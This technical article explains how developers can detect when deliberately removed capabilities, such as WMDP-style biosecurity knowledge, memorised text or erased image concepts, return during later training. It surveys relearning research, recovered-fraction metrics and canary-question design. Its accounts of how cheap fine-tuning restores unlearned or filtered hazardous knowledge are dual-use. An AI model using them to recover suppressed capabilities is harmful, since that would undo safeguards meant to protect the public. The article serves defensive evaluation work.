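# Monitoring checkpoints for the return of deliberately removed capabilities

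## What it means to remove a capability and for it to return

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it learns. Developers sometimes deliberately remove something a model would otherwise learn, such as laboratory knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, techniques for breaking into computers, or the text of a copyrighted book. They often keep training the model afterwards for unrelated reasons, and this can bring the removed capability back.

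Developers can watch for the return of a removed capability because they save checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive points in training. Monitoring means running the same tests on each checkpoint and comparing the results.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large body of general text. Continued pretraining extends it, often with a different mix of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on another 50 billion with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Developers call this second phase annealing or midtraining. Fine-tuning is shorter and narrower, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant or fits it to one task.

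Some removals happen so early that most of these stages are still to come. Even removal from a finished model is seldom the last step, since the developer may later update the model, teach it a new task, or let customers fine-tune it on their own data. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) therefore examines both whether the forgetting survives continued fine-tuning and whether the model can still learn new tasks.

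A developer can try to avoid the problem by removing the capability as the last step. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that a company which keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning just before deploying a model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes re-applying a stored unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) recommends its method only for models that nobody fine-tunes afterwards. These precautions are sensible, but a developer still has to check whether the old update works on the new weights, and a developer who filtered the training data has no update to re-apply.

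### The forget, adjacent and retain sets

Most removal methods work from two sets of example text. The forget set covers the subject that the developer wants to remove. The retain set represents everything else, and in practice it is a sample, such as a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model should also keep material closely related to the forget set, such as ordinary virology when the forget set covers the engineering of dangerous viruses.

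Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, test this adjacent set separately because removal tends to affect it too. They measure how far unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to a text, meaning how strongly the prediction error on that text responds to small changes in each weight. The adjacency gap is the change on the forget set minus the change on the adjacent set, and it is large and positive when a removal is well targeted. For RMU, a method described below, on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, the change was 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on the adjacent set and 0.24% on general text. RMU therefore had little effect on general text but affected the adjacent set almost as much as the forget set. The gap was about one point, slightly less than the uncertainty on the adjacent figure.

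If a developer later trains the model on ordinary biology papers, it will probably regain ordinary virology. Scores on a test that does not separate ordinary from hazardous virology will then rise, even if the hazardous knowledge has not returned.

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge uses one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), published by Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 four-choice questions (1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity, 408 on chemistry), so guessing scores 25%. Specialists wrote the questions about knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or a precursor to it, and left out anything sensitive or export-controlled. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable. One check supported the test's use as a proxy. A 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr scored about the same on 122 biosecurity questions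 too sensitive to publish as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows to cause harm.

*SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set supplied with WMDP for keywords from each question's correct answer. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model can therefore answer a good share of WMDP from knowledge that the forget set never covered, and its score can rise without it relearning anything in the forget set.

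### Five ways to remove a capability

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its prediction error, whereas gradient ascent, the simplest form of gradient-based unlearning, adjusts them to raise the error on the forget set. On a finished model this tends to damage general ability too, so many variants add a term that keeps performance on the retain set steady. Another variant, MaxEnt, pushes the model's predictions on forget text towards maximum uncertainty. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses gradient ascent during pretraining, taking one ascent step every 50 ordinary steps on medical documents that a filter had already removed from the training text.

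Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, scrambles hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one position in the text, and later layers build on it. RMU picks a layer (layer 7 in Zephyr), draws one random direction u, and fine-tunes the model to minimise

L = mean ‖h_new − c·u‖² over forget text + α · mean ‖h_new − h_old‖² over retain text.

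Here h_new and h_old are the hidden states of the edited and the original model at that layer, c sets how large the scrambled states should be, and α sets how much the retain text counts. The first term pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a large meaningless vector that later layers cannot process well. The second term keeps the hidden states for retain text close to those of the original model. Only three layers change. Zephyr's biosecurity score on WMDP fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Scores fell more in neighbouring subjects, with the virology part of MMLU dropping from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing.

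Pruning finds the neurons or weights that matter most for the forget set and deletes them, usually by setting them to zero. Selective Synaptic Dampening is a gentler method that shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. When Li and colleagues tried it on Zephyr, the biosecurity score fell only to 50.2%, and general performance suffered, with MMLU falling to 40.7%. Pruned concepts can return in the remaining neurons, even though pruning seems like the most literal kind of removal.

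Filtering the pretraining data keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues checked every training document against a list of biothreat terms. In their full pipeline, a small classifier then screens the documents that contain two or more of these terms. A stricter version discards all such documents, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtered models resist relearning far longer than models that had the knowledge removed after training, though they can still use hazardous information that appears in a prompt.

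Removable modules confine a capability to a part of the network that the developer can take out. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small extra block to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the text is about virology, training always updates the virology block but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in their experiment on real scientific text and code). The developer can then delete the block to remove most of the capability, or keep it for authorised users. They have tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters. They do not know whether later instruction tuning would reinforce or erode the separation, which is a reason to monitor the checkpoints.

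### Suppression and removal

A model that stops answering correctly may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold the knowledge in its weights without showing it, which is called suppression. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a middle level between the two, where the internal representation has weakened but not disappeared, and describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "suppression" more broadly, for anything that keeps content out of a model's output, including filters outside the model.

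RMU illustrates how hard it is to tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from hidden states, on half of the WMDP questions. The probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. They also conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it edits so few layers, and fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set did bring the score back.

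*Representational Inertia* (2026) later copied the original model's hidden states into an RMU model, one layer at a time. Restoring layer 6 returned accuracy on 100 biosecurity questions to the original level, even though two edited layers still had to process the result. The later layers therefore still worked. However, the copied states may have carried some of the original model's knowledge with them. A correction computed from the RMU model alone closed part of the gap, which is better evidence of what that model's own weights still hold.

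The result for MaxEnt is clearer. It seemed to have removed the knowledge thoroughly until Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from each forgotten subject, which reversed most of the effect. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same work for general readers, concludes that the technique "only suppressed the knowledge".

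### The four models and the recovered fraction

To say that something has returned, a developer needs something to compare the current checkpoint with. Four models come into it:

- the original model, before the removal;
- the model just after removal;
- the current checkpoint;
- the reference model, which never had the capability, usually because someone trained it from scratch without the forget set.

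Comparison with the reference model would settle most disputes, but developers rarely have one. Retraining from scratch is the usual "gold standard" for unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues note that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. A retrained model can also be a poor reference because it may still have the capability. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate undoing the effect of particular examples (untraining) from removing the whole concept behind them (unlearning). If a developer leaves out ten documents on a subject that a thousand others cover, the retrained model will still learn the subject. The training data for a proper reference model has to exclude every document that teaches the capability, and in practice nobody may be able to list them all. Glarou and Jaggi use "reference model"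 for the opposite, a model trained on unfiltered data.

Which of the four is missing depends on how the capability was removed. After filtering, the filtered model is itself close to a reference model, but there is no original, so O'Brien and colleagues trained a separate unfiltered model to serve as one. With removable modules, a single network serves as the original when the block is in place and as the reference model when the block is deleted.

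Given scores for the first three models, one number expresses how much has come back, the recovered fraction:

R = (current score − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal).

Suppose a model originally scored 65% on the biosecurity questions, 27% after removal and 40% now. Then R = (40 − 27) / (65 − 27) = 13/38, or 0.34, so the model has regained about a third of the points it lost. R is 0 if it has regained none of them and 1 if it has regained them all. R is above 1 if the checkpoint scores higher than the original model, and below 0 if it scores lower than the model did just after removal.

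R is easy to misread when the removal was weak, because the denominator is small. Dampening lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 35.0%, and RMU lowered it from 44.0% to 28.2%. A later gain of three percentage points would give R = 0.33 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

A small rebound can also mislead if little was removed in the first place. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) made 50 successive deletions from an image generator and tracked how closely its pictures still resembled the deleted ones. The method with the smallest average rebound (0.07, against 0.10 and 0.12 for two others) had also removed the least. Its similarity score was 0.61 immediately after deletion, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the others. It therefore makes sense to report the raw scores next to R.

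The score after removal may also be low partly because removal damaged the model's general ability. In the invented example, a reference model might reach 32% by reasoning from general biology. Five of the thirteen regained points could then reflect repaired general ability rather than hazardous knowledge, but the developer cannot tell whether they do without a reference model.

### Three events a monitor might report

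R computed from test answers covers only the most visible kind of return, in which the model's answers show the capability. Before that, the model's hidden states may carry the knowledge while its answers stay wrong, or the model may need less training than before to relearn the capability.

A small experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows how these can differ. An edit stopped a model from completing a planted secret, but a probe could still read the secret from the hidden states with a perfect score, and a single training step on the secret brought it back. Fifty steps on background text that never mentioned the secret did not bring it back, and its probability stayed below 0.0026. Questioning the model during those fifty steps would not have revealed that one step on the secret could restore it.

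Relearning speed means little unless it is compared with that of the model just after removal, because a model that never had the capability can acquire it with enough data. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery even from filtered models under heavier fine-tuning. If the model just after removal needed 400 training steps to reach some score and the current checkpoint needs 100, the capability has come closer to returning, even if both models give the same wrong answers before retraining.

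How much each event matters depends on who can access or change the weights. If outsiders can only query the model, a change in its answers matters most. Once they can fine-tune or download it, how easily it can relearn the capability matters at least as much.

Developers can use five kinds of signal. Canary questions are fixed test questions given to every checkpoint, and correct answers would signal that the capability has returned. Probes test whether a concept can be read from the hidden states before it appears in the answers. Representation similarity measures how alike the hidden states of two checkpoints are on the same inputs, which shows whether the current checkpoint is drifting back towards the original. Neuron and feature tracking follows the parts of the network that carried the concept or might take it over. Short retraining tests fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on a little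 relevant text and measure how quickly the capability comes back.

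## Which later training brings removed capabilities back

Whether later training is likely to restore a removed capability depends heavily on how the developer removed it and how close the new training data are to the removed subject. Data on the subject itself restore the capability fastest. Related public text can also restore it, as can text that only shares the same form and sometimes even unrelated text.

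Most of the evidence comes from research on attacks, in which someone fine-tunes a model to restore capabilities its developer removed. Ordinary training often uses similar data, and the weights change in the same way whatever the purpose, so these experiments also indicate what can happen by accident.

### The removed subject itself

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on one part of the forget set and then asked them about another part. This test is more informative than training on the whole forget set, where it is no surprise if the capability returns.

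One experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, whom a model cannot have learned about anywhere else. The researchers applied gradient ascent to a small model, Phi-1.5, to remove 200 pairs about ten authors. They then fine-tuned it on some of those pairs, excluding every pair that mentioned one chosen book by each author, and the model began to produce the excluded titles. In another experiment, they removed knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7b, then retrained it on passages that never contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model again gave "Hermione Granger" as an answer.

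In both experiments, retraining could bring back the missing words in more than 70% of attempts after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. The researchers had checked that the retraining text alone was not enough to infer the answers, so the weights must still have held them. The size of a leak is therefore a poor guide to its effect, because a few documents on a removed subject that slip past a filter into later training data may restore facts they do not contain.

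More retraining did not always restore more of a removed capability. In the TOFU experiment, success fell for every version of the model after 40 steps of retraining. A capability can return and fade again within one training run, so a developer who saves checkpoints far apart may miss it.

Relearning also works after pruning, as Lo and colleagues found in work that Hu and colleagues cite.

### Related public material

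Later training data are more likely to contain harmless text on a neighbouring subject than text from the forget set. To test the first case, Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer and found public articles on the same general topics. A language model turned the articles into paragraphs of background knowledge, and the researchers made sure that no paragraph answered a test question. They asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs.

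Relearning also largely restored capabilities removed with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Zephyr scored 5.92 before removal, between 1 and 1.67 after three different unlearning methods, and between 5.08 and 5.2 after relearning on text that contained none of the answers. The recovered fraction was 0.83 to 0.85.

Some of this gain may be repaired fluency rather than regained knowledge, and the experiment had no reference model to tell them apart. Another of their results is harder to explain as repaired fluency. They made a version of Llama-2-7b memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, removed the excerpt from the model, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the main characters, none of them taken from the excerpt. In some cases the model again completed passages from the book word for word.

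The format of a test also affects whether it detects a returned capability. After relearning, a model that had undergone RMU again answered multiple-choice questions correctly, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences correctly.

### Text of the same form

These results suggest that a developer should watch for retraining text on subjects related to the removed capability. BLUR, a later benchmark, seemed to confirm this. It sorts this text into three levels of relatedness to the forget set and reports stronger recovery at the higher levels.

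*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the BLUR experiments and found a flaw in the comparison. The three sets differ in size, and BLUR trains for one pass over each, so a larger set means more training steps. When the researchers gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, the nonsense filler "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much of the removed knowledge as descriptions of Harry Potter.

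They propose that similar wording matters more than a similar subject. To measure it, they score two sentences as

Sim = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence),

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other. Identical sentences score 1.

They tested the idea on TOFU, after removing ten authors from Llama-2-7b-chat. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given a date and place of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born (average similarity to the target questions 0.23). The other contained questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the target questions (0.45). After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, even long training on the first set did not restore the removed names, although its questions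 mention the authors by name. A few steps on the second set did restore them. The pattern held for two other unlearning methods, including SCRUB, which had suppressed the names soonest and for which training on the second set restored them completely.

Another experiment supports wording as a cause. The researchers rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which lowered its similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased set, the names did not return.

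The result may not carry over fully to ordinary text, since TOFU questions follow unusually rigid templates. The similarly worded questions also came from the retain set, which the model had already learned and kept, so familiarity may have contributed. On the Harry Potter task, the three BLUR sets had similarity scores of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, which are too close to test the effect of similarity. Still, a developer who screened later training data only by subject would have let through the questions that did the most to restore the names.

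Image generators show a comparable effect with no sentence templates involved. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, and then fine-tuned it as an ordinary developer might. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities, fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities, and used a face classifier to measure how often requests for an erased celebrity produced a recognisable likeness. In another, they erased violence, self-harm, hate and harassment, and used a second classifier to count unsafe pictures. The table gives their results for four of the seven erasing methods they tried.

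| Erasing method | Celebrities: after erasure | Celebrities: after fine-tuning | Unsafe pictures: after erasure | Unsafe pictures: after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

ESD and EraseDiff erase a concept by fine-tuning the model. UCE calculates a direct edit to the weights that link words to pictures, so that a celebrity's name leads to something general such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this explains why UCE's erasure of celebrities was so stable. Its stability for unsafe pictures means much less, because 65% of the requests still produced an unsafe picture right after the erasure.

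Erased concepts returned after very little training. In a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 pictures were enough to bring erased celebrities back. Some erased concepts also appeared when the prompt didn't ask for them. For example, after fine-tuning, a request for an aeroplane could produce a car, one of the erased objects.

### Retained and unrelated data

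*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied relearning in image classifiers because training a reference model is practical for a small classifier. Many of its experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes so unusual that a network tends to misclassify them unless it has trained on them. The reference model labelled just under half of them correctly.

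Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on the 500 forget-set pictures to about the reference model's level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone, which contains none of those pictures. For SCRUB and two other methods, accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The reference model received the same training and stayed at about 50%. Training on other aeroplanes therefore cannot explain the rise, and the unlearned networks must have kept something that the reference model never had.

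Unusual pictures were essential because the reference model was already almost perfect on typical aeroplanes. Accuracy on typical aeroplanes could not distinguish a network that had retained the pictures it was meant to forget from one that simply recognised aeroplanes. Language models likewise need test items that a model which never had the capability should fail.

The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on pictures new to the network instead of on the retain set, so repeating old training data may carry more risk than adding new data of the same kind.

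The evidence for language models is more mixed. Training on unrelated text can bring a removed capability back, but not reliably. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment by Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid circuit breaking, a removal method that turns the hidden states for hazardous text away from their original direction. In a test with lists of names, Hu and colleagues found that training on gibberish raised the success rate only from 0% to 9%. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fifty training steps on background text did not restore the planted secret.

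### Why the training data need not contain the answer

These results have several compatible explanations. Hu and colleagues point to associations that unlearning leaves in place. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", "Mark" became more probable along with "Anthony", although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text. Stronger original associations were more likely to return. After the longest retraining (17 steps), the pair came back every time if it had appeared seven times in the original data, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

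To see which words unlearning suppresses, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is ...") and its keyword (the name), and compared the prediction error on the two. During gradient ascent, the error grew faster on the template than on the name. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of the template that normally leads to the name. Training on the same template with other names restores it, and the model can then produce the old name again. Rephrasing the forget set kept the two errors about equal, which fits the finding that rephrasing also prevented the forgotten answers from returning.

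Both explanations concern text. For image generators, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear model. Call the directions that encode the erased concept C, and the directions in which the fine-tuning data change the model S. If S and C overlap, fine-tuning also changes the model along C. Their first result is a lower limit on the training signal that reaches C after a perfect erasure:

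signal within C ≥ 2 · √(1 − α) · √γ.

An image generator learns by removing noise that the developer has added to pictures. Here α is the share of the picture that survives the noise, and γ measures the smallest overlap between any direction in S and the directions in C. Another result shows that even a weak signal can greatly change the weights along directions in which the fine-tuning data vary little.

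The researchers conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. That doesn't follow from their formula, because γ is zero if even one fine-tuning direction has no overlap with C. The formula is more useful as a picture of the mechanism. Large models have many shared directions, so training on ordinary data will often affect those that a removal has changed.

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning moves the weights, using the L2 distance between the original and the unlearned network. The methods that failed on retained data had moved the weights only a little. The researchers also mixed the weights of the two networks in varying proportions. For SCRUB, every mixture still worked well, as if the two networks lay in the same valley of the loss landscape. Mixtures of the original and the reference model performed badly, which suggests that the reference model lay in a different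 valley.

Researchers tested whether a removal resists relearning better when it moves the model's weights further from the original weights. They built methods that increase this distance, such as adding random noise to all the weights and then retraining on the retain set. These removals resisted relearning much better, but the models lost some accuracy on new pictures. A developer can measure the distance before any later training starts, and a short distance is a reason to check early checkpoints often. A large distance doesn't prove that a removal is safe, though, because the evidence comes from small image classifiers.

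Distance alone does not explain why unrelated training would move the weights back towards the original rather than somewhere else. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, investigated this in two-layer networks, which are small enough for researchers to read the weights directly. Each network learned to detect whether any of several clauses was true. Each clause stood for one concept and might require, for example, four particular input variables to be on together. Researchers could tell from the first-layer weights which clauses the network could detect.

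The researchers erased one clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent, which works as it does in language models. The second, the task-vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the network on the unwanted clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. The third, distillation, trains a student network to imitate the original, using only data without the unwanted clause. The researchers then fine-tuned the resulting networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how long a typical network took to once again detect at least 80% of the true cases of the erased clause.

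| Erasing method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs (54% of runs did not recover) |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% did not recover) |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | no recovery | no recovery |

Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the direction of the weights for the erased clause. Distillation produced entirely different weights, and unrelated training never restored the clause in the distilled model. This agrees with Siddiqui and colleagues' finding about the distance between weights.

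Kodama and colleagues then compared the weight change that erased the clause with the one that later fine-tuning made. They calculated how much of the later change ran along the same line as the erasing change, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For networks that had the clause erased with a task vector and were then trained on unrelated clauses, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00. These networks could detect the clause again, so their weights had presumably moved back along that line. The researchers take this as evidence that unrelated training tends to restore features that several clauses share, and that random drift is a poor explanation.

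Their measure captures only direction, so a value of 1 could mean a complete reversal or a small step backwards. Such high values may also have a simpler explanation, because the variables in a clause play interchangeable roles and their weights may tend to rise and fall together in almost any training. The recovery times are stronger evidence than this measure. Nobody has yet shown the same reversal in a large language model.

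### Models trained on filtered data

A model trained on filtered data never had the capability, so later training has to teach it the subject rather than reverse a removal. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, on the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of this training, whereas earlier removal methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on WikiText, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

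One of their failed experiments suggests that a rise in test scores can be a false alarm. They added deliberately incorrect biology documents to the annealing phase, hoping to make the models still harder to retrain, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology often rose. The false documents cannot have taught the models the right answers. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text helped the models exploit clues in the wording of the questions.

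The result for protein language models was less reassuring. These models learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a text model predicts words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied them in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens, leaving out all viral proteins, and then fine-tuned them on the excluded sequences. Within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, models of every size predicted unseen viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size.

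The largest model cost the most to restore, but still took less than $80 of computing time. Larger models learned more from each training step, but filtering had also left them further behind. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can release a model's weights openly. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without data from dangerous pathogens. The data company Scale and its academic partners had already found that harmful knowledge may persist in its hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

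The results for protein and text models conflict less than they seem to, because both the amount of fine-tuning and the tests differed. The text models were fine-tuned on about 0.06% as many tokens as in their original training. The protein models were fine-tuned on 1.4 billion tokens, or about 0.44%, which is roughly eight times as large a share. WMDP tests knowledge of facts, while the protein test only requires predicting sequences. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the runs by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50, so a filter that withstands thousands of steps may still be cheap to attack.

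Another protein experiment is more relevant to developers who don't intend to train on the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins, which the filter had not removed. Its score on viral proteins (a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, so R would be 0.63. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so some of the apparent return was general improvement at the task. A developer who compares each new checkpoint with the unfiltered model's old score will overstate how much has come back.

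### The stages to watch most closely

Continued pretraining needs the closest monitoring, although researchers have studied it least. The annealing phase in *Deep Ignorance* was more than 150 times as long as the longest fine-tuning run on the same models. None of these experiments trained an unlearned language model for that long, and Suriyakumar and colleagues list long series of updates as an open problem. Long training gives a removed capability more chances to return, but it might also overwrite what is left of the capability, as the decline after 40 steps in the TOFU experiment hints.

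The content of continued pretraining is also a concern because developers often add specialist text at this stage, and that text is more likely to touch on the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues' list of biothreat terms flagged a slightly larger share of the annealing documents (9.36%) than of the pretraining documents. Developers may also repeat older data to preserve general ability, and retained data restored the forgotten pictures in the image classifiers. Before this stage, a developer should run the original filter over the new data, including any that a supplier describes as general.

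Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions and follow requests, comes next. It is much shorter, but it consists largely of questions and answers in a few standard forms. The results on wording suggest that harmless examples could restore the removed answers if the forget set used the same forms. Fine-tuning by customers carries a similar risk, and the developer may not be able to inspect their data.

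Developers should decide how often to test based on how they removed the capability. An unlearned capability can return within 20 steps, so the developer should save several checkpoints near the start of each new training stage and space them out later. If the developer removed the capability by filtering the training data, its return depends mainly on whether the model can learn the subject from the new data, so checking that data thoroughly will probably achieve more than testing the model every few steps.

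## Asking canary questions at every checkpoint

Canary questions are the simplest way to test a checkpoint. The name comes from the caged birds that warned miners of gas, and researchers also use "canary" for two other things. In privacy research, a canary is an invented secret, such as a four-digit code, planted in the training data to see whether the finished model can repeat it. In audits of training, a canary can be a trigger paired with a response. The auditor rewards an odd style of answer whenever a document contains a certain marker, then checks whether the model has learned to answer that way. Unlike both of these, canary questions don't require the developer or auditor to add anything to the training data.

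### Building the question set

A developer starts by listing what the removal should have covered and drawing questions from every part of the list. It helps to label each question by whether the forget set contains its answer, because many WMDP cybersecurity questions are about things that aren't in the forget set.

A good canary question is one the original model could answer but a model without the capability could not. Lucky guesses make the first condition harder to check. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. If it scores 65%, it knows about 53% of the answers and has guessed another 12% correctly, so nearly a fifth of its right answers are luck. The developer can ask each question several times with the options in different orders and keep only the questions the model gets right every time. A reference model is the best check on the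 second condition. Without one, the developer can show another model the answer options but not the question. If that model still tends to pick the right option, the wording probably gives the answer away.

The canary questions have to stay out of all later training data, along with paraphrases and articles that quote them. This is difficult with a public test such as WMDP, whose questions may turn up in ordinary web text, so it makes sense to write some questions privately and hold a few back until a score looks suspicious. The developer also shouldn't use these questions to choose between removal methods. That would favour whichever model happened to do badly on them, and a later checkpoint could then score higher even if the capability had not returned.

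The next step is to add two control sets, one on adjacent material and one on unrelated subjects. Suppose the canary score rises by eight points between two checkpoints. If both control scores rise by about as much, the model has probably improved in general. If neither changes, a return is more likely. The hardest case to interpret is when the canary and adjacent scores rise together and the unrelated score stays flat, because the model may have relearned only the adjacent material.

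Everything except the checkpoint should stay the same between tests, including the prompts, option order, text-generation settings and the version of any grading model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Internal features that detect harm were interacting with refusal features, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. A new system prompt or a round of safety training could therefore lower a canary score, or raise it again, without changing what the model knows.

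Before any further training, the developer records scores for the original model and for the model just after removal, the two baselines used to calculate the recovered fraction. A reference model's score also helps, because even a model that has completely forgotten the material seldom scores zero. In the forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, the original model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.992, and a model standing in for perfect unlearning still gave them 0.104. A score well below 0.104 would suggest suppression rather than an especially thorough removal. The developer should keep the result for every question, since some answers can return while others fade, leaving the average unchanged. The question set also has to be large enough to tell a small return from chance.

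### Letters, answer texts and open answers

WMDP scores a model by the answer letter it chooses. This takes little compute, but the model has to match the right answer to its letter, and training can damage or repair that ability without affecting the knowledge being tested.

Another way is to leave out the letters and calculate how probable the model finds the text of each answer. For an answer of n tokens, a common score is

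s = (1/n) · Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens of the answer).

Dividing by n keeps long answers from being at a disadvantage, since every extra token lowers the total probability. The model passes if the right answer has the highest score. The developer can also record the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. If the margin rises from −2 to −0.5 over several checkpoints, the developer can see that the gap is closing before the right answer scores highest.

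Open-ended questions are the closest to real use. The model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, and a person or another model grades it. This takes longer, and the grader's mistakes add errors to the results.

These methods can disagree in either direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose wrong letters for answers it knew, whereas the RMU model that Hu and colleagues retrained chose the right answers but could not complete sentences correctly. In *Ghost Hunt*, a paper on switching off hidden behaviours, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. Because of such damage, a test that uses only open answers could miss a capability that has returned.

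### The 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap (2026) make the broadest comparison of letter choice with answer text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

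The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that some of the models scored close to 25% when they answered by letter, about what guessing would give. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answer texts on the questions each model had answered correctly before unlearning. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of those questions.

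Random ranking would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time. But right answers may also be more plausible as text than wrong ones, and measuring how much that contributes would require a reference model. The study's experiments on neurons are better evidence that the knowledge was still there.

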